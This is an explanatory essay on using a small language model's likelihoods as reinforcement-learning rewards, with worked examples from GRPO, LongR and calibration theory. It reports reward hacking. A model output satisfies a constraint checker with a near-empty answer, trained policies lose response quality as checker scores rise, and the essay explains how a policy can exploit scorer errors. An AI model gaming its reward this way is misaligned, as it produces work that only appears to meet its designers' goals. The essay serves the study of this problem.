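# Reward hacking when a small language model's likelihoods stand in for true conditional probabilities

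## How a small model's probabilities become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. For a maths problem, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because a short program can compare the response with the known correct answer. Many tasks cannot be checked this way, such as finding the passage that matters in a long contract. For these tasks, researchers have begun to compute rewards from the probabilities that a second language model, often a small one, assigns to text.

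The reward uses the small model's probabilities in place of the true ones, meaning how often one piece of text actually follows another. These estimates may be quite good on ordinary text. But training searches for whatever text scores highest, which may be neither ordinary nor useful. The small model's probabilities for that text may be wrong, or they may be exactly right and still measure something other than what the designers wanted. A more accurate model would help only with the first problem.

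### Scoring a text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. For a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each, it is about 0.00003. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle. This sum is the passage's log-likelihood, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

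The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so researchers usually flip the sign. They then divide by the number of tokens to get the average negative log-likelihood, or loss. A loss of 0 means that the model gave each actual token a probability of 1. A loss of 0.4 nats corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.67, a loss of 1.0 to about 0.37, and a loss of 4.0 to about 0.018. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and carries the same information.

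A language model can score an existing text faster than it can write a new one. Writing takes one forward pass per token, because each token depends on the ones before it, while scoring takes a single pass over the whole text. In that pass, called teacher forcing, the model computes the probability of each actual token given the actual tokens before it. The score also depends on what precedes the text. When a sentence follows a document that contains it, its loss is lower than when it stands alone, and the size of the drop is the information gain from the document. Most rewards in this field are some form of information gain.

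The scorer is the model whose probabilities make up the reward. Many papers call it the verifier, but others use that word for a program or judge model that returns a verdict on an answer. Checker is a clearer name for that kind of program or model.

### From rewards to updates

The model being trained is the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here the actions are tokens. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which is to split the response into reasoning and final answer, compare the answer with the reference answer in the training data, and return 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training system, returns 1 or −1 instead.

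Raw rewards say little on their own, because some questions are easier than others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a simple correction, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

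It then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in responses with a negative one. Suppose four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that this holds no matter how many of the responses were wrong.

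Many setups also include a KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training, called the reference model, and penalise the policy as its probabilities drift from the copy's. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over text that the policy writes, of the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on the reference model's outputs is accurate near those outputs, and the penalty helps keep the policy close to them. The DAPO team dropped the penalty on the grounds that a policy learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. They arguably didn't need it, because their reward was a rule that checks final answers. They had chosen a rule because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

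Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. The proxy reward is the number that training maximises, and the true reward is what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong pressure to optimise it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives a clear example using multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that names an answer. On the hinted questions, the proxy reward is 1 for giving the hinted answer, while the true reward is 1 only for giving the correct one. When the hint is wrong, a policy that follows it gets full proxy reward and no true reward.

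Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied requests with an added constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this response full marks, but judge models rated it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer to the request without the constraint. When the researchers trained five smaller model configurations on rewards from such checkers, average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 on a 100-point scale, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a 10-point scale. These rewards did not use likelihoods, but reward hacking is a risk with rewards in general, including those based on likelihoods.

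### Why right-or-wrong rewards were not enough

Rules that check answers are hard to beat on accuracy, but one reason to use other rewards is that rules don't cover every task. They work for numbers and code, but badly for free-form answers, where a correct response may share few words with the reference. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give this as their main motive in *RLPR*. They note that the usual alternative, training a special model to judge answers, takes a lot of annotation and often yields poor rewards anyway. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that someone has to design a binary reward for every benchmark. A likelihood reward needs only a text to score, which training data already contain.

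The other reason is that the reward is sparse. On a hard question, every response in the group may be wrong, and then the advantages are all zero. DAPO discards any group in which the responses are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps the batch useful, but the model learns nothing from the hardest questions. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also criticizes binary rewards for being coarse. Two wrong responses both get 0, even if one is a single slip from the answer and the other is nonsense. A likelihood can distinguish them, since the reference answer will usually be more probable after the better reasoning.

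Long documents make sparseness much worse, and Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, worked out by how much. They divide a document into chunks and treat the policy as doing two jobs, selecting the chunks that matter and then answering from them. Under an outcome reward, they prove, the learning signal for selecting a given essential chunk can be no larger than

p(1 − p) × (the most that chunk can add to the reward) × (the probability that the policy has already selected the other chunks that make it useful)

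where p is the probability of selecting the chunk. The last factor does the damage. Say a question needs four chunks, only the complete set is worth anything, and an untrained policy picks each one independently with probability 0.1. The other three are then all present one time in a thousand, and the bound is 0.09 × 0.001, or 0.00009, times the value of the chunk. The proof does rest on an idealisation, namely that the expected reward depends only on which essential chunks the policy selected. Still, it fits what Chen and colleagues saw in training, where the share of relevant chunks that the policy found soon stopped rising and answer accuracy stalled with it.

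Their solution was to reward each correctly selected chunk directly. In the example, this contributes 0.09 times the chunk's weight to the signal, with no factor of a thousandth. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 73.17 to 88.90 on RULER-QA, a test of question answering over long texts. But the method requires knowing in advance which chunks are correct, so Chen and colleagues had to build 46,000 questions with marked evidence, using a 235-billion-parameter model to write and grade them. Likelihoods seem to offer a way to reward useful evidence without marking it first, which would save all that work.

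### Scoring the reference answer or the policy's own text

Likelihood rewards come in two families, and they differ in whose text the scorer evaluates.

In one family of methods, the scorer computes how probable the reference answer is given the policy's reasoning. The policy first generates reasoning and an answer, and the training program then replaces that answer with the reference answer for scoring. Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. The policy often serves as its own scorer, as in RLPR and *GeneralThinker*.

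Token probabilities can be combined into a reward in more than one way. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* uses the plain probability of the whole reference answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that this equals the expected value of a binary reward for an exact match. If the reference answer has probability 0.3 after some piece of reasoning, a policy sampling answers from there would earn a reward of 1 three times in ten on average. The plain probability gives that average directly, without the randomness of sampling the answer. Both rewards share a weakness on long answers, whose probabilities are so small that the signal disappears. On mathematical proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on probabilities left its perplexity at 3.62, while training on log-probabilities lowered it to 3.04. In their comparison, only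 log-probability rewards did well on both short and long answers.

Average log-probability is also sensitive to small changes in the probability of an unlikely token. Yu, Ji and colleagues compare a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The difference might come only from an unexpected synonym in first place. The geometric mean, which average log-probability tracks, rises from 0.18 to 0.32, while the ordinary average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR uses the ordinary average for that reason.

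Another problem is that some answers are probable whatever the policy writes. Most papers deal with this by subtracting a baseline, which turns the reward into an information gain. RLPR subtracts the score the reference answer gets with no reasoning at all. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models that take notes on long texts, compares the reference answer's log-likelihood with and without the notes. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the documents a search returned with random ones. *Dr. Free* (2026) trains a model to write questions and subtracts the score under the best available shortcut, so a question earns little reward if a frozen scorer can reach the answer without the full evidence. *OPERA* (2026) applies the idea to creative writing, where the reference is a whole sample response. It rewards increases in the reference's log-probability because absolute perplexity depends too much on how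 hard the prompt is.

Under a group-relative algorithm such as GRPO, a baseline shared by every response in a group has no effect on its own, because subtracting the group mean removes it. RLPR's baseline depends only on the question and the reference answer, so every response in a group shares it. It can affect the update only because RLPR also clips negative values to 0.

In the other family, the scorer evaluates text that the policy itself wrote. Yoon and colleagues do this in their remedy for the five-numbers problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response given a request and a constraint depends on how well the response fits the constraint and how probable it is given the request alone. A checker measures only the fit, so they add a term for the second factor, the response's average log-likelihood given the request, which the frozen reference model computes. This takes at most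 one extra forward pass per response. Rewarding higher values led the policy to repeat phrases, so they give a response a fixed bonus if its log-likelihood falls within a band and remove its entire reward if it falls above the band.

The two families differ in what the policy controls. When the scorer evaluates the reference answer, the text to predict is fixed and the policy writes what comes before it. When the scorer evaluates the policy's own text, the policy chooses the text to predict, so any baseline also depends on that choice and no longer cancels within a group. A policy could raise its information gain by finding text that is very predictable given the context or very unpredictable without it.

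### LongR

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a reward of this second kind in *LongR*, for questions about long documents. (RLPR's first author is a different Yu.) Like Chen and colleagues before them, they aim to reward a policy for finding the right evidence, but without anyone marking the evidence first.

The prompt tells the policy to search the document, to quote exact snippets in square brackets as it reasons, and then to answer. A script extracts whatever stands in the brackets. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, then computes two losses for each quote s. One is L(s), the loss on the quote by itself. The other is L(s | x, c), the loss when the query x and the document c come first. The reward for the quote is

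r = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

This is the relative information gain, or the share of the quote's original loss that the query and document remove. It is 1 if they make the quote fully predictable, 0 if they make no difference, and negative if they make the quote harder to predict.

Dividing by L(s) is meant to make rewards comparable across different kinds of quotes. Without it, a technical passage full of odd names could get a higher reward than a plain one just because it starts from a higher loss. A version of LongR that used the undivided gain scored lower.

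The contextual reward for a whole response is the average of r over its unique quotes, or 0 if it has no quotes. Repeating a good quote therefore adds nothing, and adding a weak quote to a strong one lowers the average. But a weak quote on its own still gives a higher reward than no quotes, as long as its r is above zero.

The reward depends on Qwen3-4B's probabilities being accurate enough, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. They reason that a model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens gives a "sufficiently accurate estimate of the true conditional and marginal probabilities" for measuring information gain. The conditional probability is that of the quote given the query and document, and the marginal is that of the quote alone. They also judged that a larger model would take too much compute, because the scorer has to process every quote in every response throughout training,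 with a long document in front of it each time. They call the choice a pragmatic trade-off. They also trained with smaller and larger scorers and compared the benchmark results, which is a sensible check, though benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether the probabilities are accurate. The size of the pretraining corpus is also indirect evidence, since it is a reason to expect good predictions on the kind of text the corpus contained.

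Some made-up numbers show how the formula behaves.

| Quote | Loss alone | Loss with query and document | Gain in nats per token | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific detail, such as an ID code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| A commonplace sentence | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| A phrase that is nearly certain anyway | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 | −3.00 |

The specific detail is nearly impossible to guess without the document but easy to predict when the model can copy it from there, so it earns 0.90. The commonplace sentence earns 0.40 because it was already fairly predictable, so the document improves the prediction less. Yu and colleagues show a similar pair built from benchmark material, in which a common-sense sentence unrelated to the question gets 0.38 and the target evidence, which contains a long random identifier, gets 0.91. The target evidence ranks higher, as they want, but the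 irrelevant sentence still gets a reward well above zero.

A gap of 0.5 between the contextual rewards of two quotes can have a large effect on training, even though LongR also gives 1.0 for correct formatting and 2.0 for a correct answer. Suppose four responses are all well formatted and all wrong, and their contextual rewards are 0.90, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives group-relative advantages of 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. A binary reward would give the same advantages if one response in four were correct. In such a group, differences in contextual reward alone set the direction of the update. It is less clear whether LongR's policy learns from such groups. Yu and colleagues train with DAPO, which as published discards groups with no correct answer, but they do not specify whether their filter uses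 accuracy or total reward. They also do not make clear whether they use a KL penalty. Their general objective includes one, DAPO omits it, and their training settings list no weight for it.

In the last row of the table, each token of the phrase had a probability of about 0.95 without the document and about 0.82 with it. The loss rose by only 0.15 nats, but the formula divides that change by the starting loss of 0.05, so the reward is −3. If the starting loss were 0.01 and the loss with the document were unchanged, the reward would be −19. The reward cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a single quote like this can outweigh everything else in the response. A well-formatted, correct answer whose only quote scores −3 gets 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, less than the 1 given to a well-formatted wrong answer with no quotes.

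For this reason Yu and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces any reward below −1 with −1. Assuming a wrong answer gets an accuracy reward of 0, their weights then give a well-formatted correct answer at least 2 and a well-formatted wrong answer at most 2, so bad quotes can no longer push a right answer below a wrong one. This variant does not handle a starting loss of exactly zero, where the formula is undefined.

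On LongBench v2, a multiple-choice benchmark of 503 questions about long texts, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 36.23 overall without clipping and 36.98 with it, and scores on every subset rose by between 0.56 and 1.04 points. A policy trained with the same quotation prompt but only the formatting and answer rewards scored 31.81, so the contextual reward seems to add several points with or without clipping. The 0.75-point gain from clipping is less certain, because the unclipped policy's overall score ranged from 35.79 to 37.77 when Yu and colleagues re-ran it with different random seeds for generating its answers.

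## What the small model's probabilities estimate

LongR depends on Qwen3-4B's probabilities being close to the true ones. The true probability of rolling a six has a clear meaning because anyone can roll the die many times and count. The true probability of a sentence is less clear, because most sentences occur only once and counting doesn't help. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, compare a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke with a line of garbled near-English. Both are probably new, but most people would agree that the Diet Coke sentence is far more probable.

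One way to define the true conditional probability of a passage is to imagine a process that produces texts, such as drawing documents at random from an enormous collection. The probability is the share of times that the passage comes next, among all the times that the process produces a given context. This works even for passages that nobody has written yet, but the probability depends on the process. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, give the example of "That was great!", which could come from a restaurant review or a film review. They would expect it to carry a different amount of information about the reviewer's opinion in each.

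*PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) gives the example of a word-association experiment in which 94% of the people who read "shove" answered "push", while "push" made up 0.05% of the answers to all words. The information gain is the logarithm of 0.94/0.0005, or 7.54 nats. A model that estimated the frequency of "push" in English exactly would still get the information gain wrong, because the baseline is the word's frequency among the experiment's answers.

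For LongR, the process could be people writing ordinary web pages, careful readers picking out quotes to answer a question, or the policy writing responses during training. Yu and colleagues don't specify which. Their argument from the size of the pretraining corpus fits web pages best, but the scorer has to evaluate what the policy writes.

The baseline leaves out both the query and the document, so it corresponds to the true probability that a text opens with the quote. Few texts open with "He then signed the second copy." Almost any story before that sentence would make it more probable, so part of its information gain has little to do with this particular document. Another part may come from the query, if the quote repeats words from it.

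### Errors with and without the context

Let P be the true probability of a passage and q the scorer's probability for it. The estimation error is

e = log q − log P

which is also how LeBrun and colleagues define it. An error of −0.7 means that the scorer's probability is about half the true one, and an error of +0.7 means that it is about double.

An information gain is a difference between two log-probabilities of the same passage, so it contains two estimation errors:

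measured gain − true gain = e(with context) − e(without context)

If the scorer gives a rare surname a tenth of its true probability both with and without the document, the errors cancel and the information gain is exactly right. This is an advantage over raw likelihood, but the errors cancel only when they are equal, and the scorer's task differs between the two cases. It can copy the surname token by token when it has the document, but otherwise it has to estimate how often a text would open with that surname. If its log-probability is accurate with the document and 5 nats too low without it, the measured gain is 5 nats too high.

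Over passages that the true process produces, the average of e is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and q, so it is never positive. The average measured gain therefore equals the average true gain, plus the scorer's divergence from P without the context, minus its divergence with the context. On average, the scorer overstates what documents contribute if its divergence is larger without them, and understates it if its divergence is larger with them, as can happen when it handles long inputs poorly.

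LongR's reward divides the gain by the starting loss, so the scorer's errors cancel less easily. In the earlier made-up example, the ID code had losses of 4.0 alone and 0.4 in context, for a reward of 0.90. If these are the true values and the scorer's log-probabilities are 0.5 nats per token too low both times, its losses are 4.5 and 0.9. The gain is still 3.6, but the reward falls to 0.80. For the commonplace sentence, with losses of 1.0 and 0.6, the same error lowers the reward from 0.40 to 0.27. The ratio stays correct only if the scorer inflates both losses by the same factor.

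Rewards that score a reference answer are a little safer in this respect, because their shared baseline usually cancels under GRPO, along with its error. The remaining error in comparing two responses is the difference between the scorer's errors after each one. Those errors are probably similar if both responses are in the same ordinary style, and less similar if one is strange.

### Information that a limited model can use

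*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers another way to view the difference between q and P, which we have so far counted as a mistake. In the paper's example, someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. Mutual information in Shannon's theory is the average true gain, and it is high between the messages and the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt the messages. But the messages are useless to someone who can't decrypt them.

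Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set of predictors V, which they call a predictive family. V might contain every function that a certain kind of neural network can compute. The V-entropy of Y, written H_V(Y), is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when predicting Y with no input. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(Y | X), is the lowest average loss when the predictor also receives X. V-information is the difference:

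I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller V, it is the information about Y that predictors in V can extract from X. It can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore their input.

Ethayarajh and colleagues added a version for single cases, pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log g′[x](y) − log g[∅](y)

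Here g′ is the best predictor in V with the input, g is the best one without it, and ∅ is an empty input. V-information is the average PVI over all cases. A single value can be negative, which means the model would have predicted that case better by ignoring the input. Values also depend on the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found correlations above 0.80 between four older language models' PVI estimates on a dataset of logical relations between sentences, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on a dataset of grammaticality judgements.

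Apart from LongR's division by the starting loss, this is almost the same calculation as the information gain in a likelihood reward. A small scorer's gain reflects only the information the scorer can use, so it is closer to V-information than to Shannon information. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned one model with inputs and another without them, on data like the test data, to approximate the best predictors in V. By contrast, a likelihood reward typically uses one frozen model for both predictions, without fine-tuning it for either, so even its average gain can be negative. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) comes closer to the frozen case because it measures PVI through prompts. It also cites work that used PVI to judge explanations and found that PVI tracked the flow of information in good chains of reasoning.

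A calculation on X can increase its V-information about Y, as decryption does. It can't increase X's Shannon information about Y, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. This difference matters a lot for rewards. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) explains that when processing increases V-information, it adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

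Suppose the question is 17 × 23, and a weak scorer gives the correct answer, 391, a probability of 0.02. The policy then writes "391" in a note, which raises the probability to 0.98. The information gain is the logarithm of 49, or about 3.9 nats. A predictor with unlimited computation would have given 391 a probability of 1 from the start, so the note would add nothing for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a conditional form of V-information, which measures what an input adds to something the model already has. Given the question, the note has large conditional V-information about the answer, although its conditional Shannon information is zero.

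A limited scorer is useful because most reasoning makes an answer easier to predict without adding information about it. For example, a worked solution to a maths problem contains no Shannon information about the answer beyond what the problem already contains. A reward based on Shannon information would be zero for the solution, but a reward based on a limited scorer can be positive for each step that makes the answer easier to predict.

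The reward can be exploited because the scorer measures only how much easier 391 has become to predict. The note gets 3.9 nats whether the policy multiplied the numbers, remembered the product or guessed. The reward also depends on what this particular scorer predicts poorly. A scorer that can multiply would give the note almost no reward, and one with an unusual weakness would reward text that happens to compensate for it.

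### How good the estimates are

Nobody can look up the true conditional probabilities for ordinary English, so researchers test language models in cases where they know the probabilities or can approximate them by asking many people.

Older results gave good reason to doubt that a low average loss makes a model's probabilities accurate over long texts. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound on the gap between a text property's true average and its average in the model's own texts. For a property scored from 0 to 1, a 1,000-word text and a loss 0.01 nats per word above the best possible, the bound is the square root of 2 × 1,000 × 0.01, or about 4.5, which rules out nothing because the gap can't exceed 1. A mismatch also appeared in practice, where GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real web text but the corresponding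 figure for its own long generations was 61.2.

LeBrun and colleagues tested how accurately language models estimate the probabilities of individual sentences. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, so they could compute the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probabilities of the test sentences, and the error was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error but did not remove it.

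The models had assigned the missing probability to malformed text. When LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens at random, up to 30 times per sentence, the models overestimated the probability of the damaged sentences. The models were small by current standards, and an artificial language may differ from a natural one. But the pattern is relevant to information gain because the errors have opposite signs for different kinds of text, so they would add up in a comparison instead of cancelling.

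Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, used prompts that state the odds. In one, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. On the marble problems and a set of similar word problems, all twelve models tested did worse than a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the models put far too much probability on one option. The order and identity of the colours also mattered, and GPT-4o mini tended to pick the colour mentioned first when the second was white.

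These models are now old, and newer ones may do better at marbles. Instruction tuning is still a concern for LongR, which scores with the released Qwen3-4B rather than the base version. The argument from pretraining applies most directly to the base version, because no later training has changed its probabilities.

A more recent comparison found an error in the other direction. In a cloze test, people fill in the missing word of a sentence, and the share who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that models gave a probability of only around 25% to words that 75% of people supplied. On average the models did reasonably well on words that almost everyone or almost no one supplied, but they spread probability too evenly in between. Some of this gap may not be error, because completing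 sentences in an experiment is a different process from writing web pages, and a model could predict one accurately but not the other.

Woodrow and Piech also used human answers as the truth. Their method, PromptNCE, shows a model an input and a few possible answers, adds an "other" option, and asks the model to write down a probability for each. Likelihood rewards use probabilities from the model's output layer instead, so results from PromptNCE are only indirect evidence about them. Written probabilities can differ from token probabilities, and Woodrow and Piech cite earlier work in which the written ones were better calibrated for models trained on human feedback. But they also included a baseline that uses token probabilities from two Llama models. The table shows how well each method ranked answers by their conditional probability, where 1 is perfect agreement with people and 0 is none.

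| Task | PromptNCE with Claude Sonnet 4 | Token probabilities, Llama-3.1 8B | Token probabilities, Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Logical relation between two sentences | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The 8-billion-parameter model, which is twice the size of LongR's scorer, did poorly on all three. With only three to five raters per comment, the human frequencies for emotion are rough, which makes those scores hard to interpret. The sentence pairs don't have this problem, since each had 100 raters.

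The model's estimates of baseline probabilities, or how common each answer is, were also a source of error. When Woodrow and Piech replaced them with the real frequencies, PromptNCE's agreement with the true information gain rose from 0.70 to 0.88 on word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 on emotions. It did not change on the sentence pairs, where the three possible labels are about equally common. Quotes from a document are more like the word associations, because some are far more common than others. Repeating the measurement may not help much. In ten runs of a simpler prompt on 50 word pairs, the model's rankings from different runs agreed with each other at 0.86 but with people's rankings at only about 0.43.

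Their last experiment is the closest to a likelihood reward. A teacher wrote short summaries of what each of 100 programming students understood, and Woodrow and Piech compared each one with a generic summary. A good score should be higher for the teacher's summary, because it contains more information about the student's code. The token-probability score from Llama-3.1 8B was higher for the teacher's summary in only 27% of comparisons on code the teacher had seen and 18% on later code, where guessing would have given 50%. PromptNCE scored the teacher's summary higher in 88% and 73.5%. The token-probability score therefore favoured the less informative text, which noise alone would not explain. The experiment covered one course and one small model, and Woodrow and Piech call it a proof of concept.

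The best evidence in favour of model estimates comes from long documents. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured how much a stretch of text helps to predict the equally long stretch after it. They scored the later stretch with and without the earlier one. The difference is an information gain, like LongR's before the division. Across four base models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the gain kept growing with the length of the stretch, and the four curves nearly coincided.

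To check that these gains reflect real information, Lufkin and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the true value for one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The bound counts only how much better the earlier text does than unrelated earlier texts would. For historical books, it was about 101 bits for stretches of 1 KiB (1,024 bytes), 600 bits for 16 KiB and 1,282 bits for 64 KiB. The model's own estimates were fairly close to these values, and results for scientific documents were similar. The calculation used only 288 unrelated texts for each stretch. A larger sample might include rare texts that happen to fit very well, which would lower the bound. They note that their figures are estimates of a lower bound, not guaranteed bounds.

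They also compared each model's actual loss with its expected loss under its own probabilities. The actual loss was 0 to 4% higher, whether the model had sixteen tokens of context or a hundred kilobytes. This is reassuring, but as they point out, it does not test calibration. A model could be too confident about half of all passages and too cautious about the other half, and the averages would still agree.

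Together, these results make LongR's assumption reasonable for average gains over ordinary prose, at least for base models larger than its scorer. They don't establish it for single quotes. The 1,282 bits are spread over some 16,000 tokens, an average of about 0.08 bits per token. Predicting a quoted ID code is very different, since it might gain several nats per token. Lufkin and colleagues also warn that their method becomes unreliable if the context is thoroughly scrambled, because the models learned only from text in normal order. Text that a policy writes under optimisation may be just as unfamiliar to the scorer.

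### What would remain with an exact scorer

Estimation error is only part of the gap between a reward and its goal:

reward − goal = (reward − reward with exact probabilities) + (reward with exact probabilities − goal)

The first bracket is the effect of estimation error. The second is specification error, which remains even if q equals P for every passage.

For example, LongR is meant to get the policy to find relevant evidence, but any sentence quoted from a document becomes much more probable once the scorer has that document. Suppose a document has 1,000 sentences, each 30 tokens long and with a loss of 4.0 nats per token when it stands alone. In the true process, a reader sees the question and the document and then copies out one sentence, picking the relevant one half the time and each of the others with probability 0.0005.

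An exact scorer using these odds would give the relevant sentence a total loss of 0.69 nats in context, or 0.023 per token, and a reward of 0.99. It would give an irrelevant sentence a loss of 7.6 nats, or 0.25 per token, and a reward of 0.94. The relevant sentence is a thousand times more probable, yet the rewards differ by only about 0.06, because all the loss comes from the choice of sentence and the formula averages it over 30 tokens whose copying is certain. The exact scorer would also give the same reward whether or not the policy used the quote to reach its answer.

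In other cases, exact probabilities would make the reward worse. The reward can teach arithmetic, for example, only because the scorer is bad at it. If P describes questions followed by their correct answers, an exact scorer would give 391 a probability of 1 after any response to the multiplication question. Good and bad reasoning would then both have an information gain of zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

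## Why good calibration on average does not prevent exploitation

A scorer can be unsafe to train against even if its errors average out to almost nothing on ordinary text. Training favors the highest-scoring outputs, so a few large overestimates can matter more than thousands of accurate scores.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, apply the idea to rewards. Of the responses that get a reward of 0.8, about 80% should be correct. More exactly, a scorer f is calibrated on a distribution D if, for cases x drawn from D and every value p that f takes,

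Pr(the event occurs | f(x) = p) = p

Calibration is defined relative to a distribution of text, so the same scorer can be calibrated on news articles and badly miscalibrated on the text that a policy writes after a thousand training steps.

A calibrated scorer can be wrong about every case. Suppose it gives 0.5 to a hundred statements, half with a true probability of 0.9 and half with 0.1. The true probabilities average 0.5, so the scorer is calibrated, but each estimate is off by 0.4. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that calibration only requires a model to be right on average at each score level, which guarantees nothing about subgroups.

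Calibration also doesn't ensure a useful ranking. If 30% of responses are correct, a scorer that gives every response 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Conversely, a scorer that adds 2 nats to every log-likelihood is badly calibrated, but its ranking is unchanged, and the extra 2 nats cancel under GRPO.

Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort cases into bins by score, measure the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Because of this weighting, even a large error barely affects the result if it is rare.

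### How training multiplies errors

Training with a KL penalty has an ideal solution that shows what happens to such errors. Let π₀ be the reference model, s(y) the score of a text y, and β the weight of the penalty. The policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Now define another policy,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for π₀ and substituting it into the objective gives

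β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π\*, which is the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by exp(s/β).

If the score is the true value v plus an error e, this factor splits in two:

exp(s/β) = exp(v/β) × exp(e/β)

The error e multiplies a text's weight by exp(e/β). This factor stays close to 1 when the penalty is strong (large β) but grows exponentially when it is weak.

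Suppose the reference model chooses among 10,000 equally good passages with equal probability. The scorer is exact on 9,999 of them and 3 nats too high on the other one. Its mean error is 0.0003 nats, and a test on 1,000 random passages would miss the overscored passage nine times out of ten. The table shows how the ideal policy exploits this error.

| β | Factor from the error | Faulty passage's share of the probability |
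|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | about 163,000 | 94% |

At β = 0.25, the average score has risen by about 2.8 nats, but the text is no better or worse because the passages are equally good. If the faulty passage were really 2 nats worse than the rest, it would still have a net advantage of 1 nat. Its share would be only 0.5% at β = 0.25 but 69% at β = 0.1, and quality would then fall as the score rose.

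A stricter condition would prevent this: for each prompt, the scores would have to be exactly calibrated at every score level over the reference model's responses. The ideal policy multiplies the probabilities of all texts with the same score by the same factor, so the mix of good and bad texts at each level does not change, and the scores would remain correct on average after training. In the example, the scorer fails this condition at only one score level, which contains 0.01% of the text.

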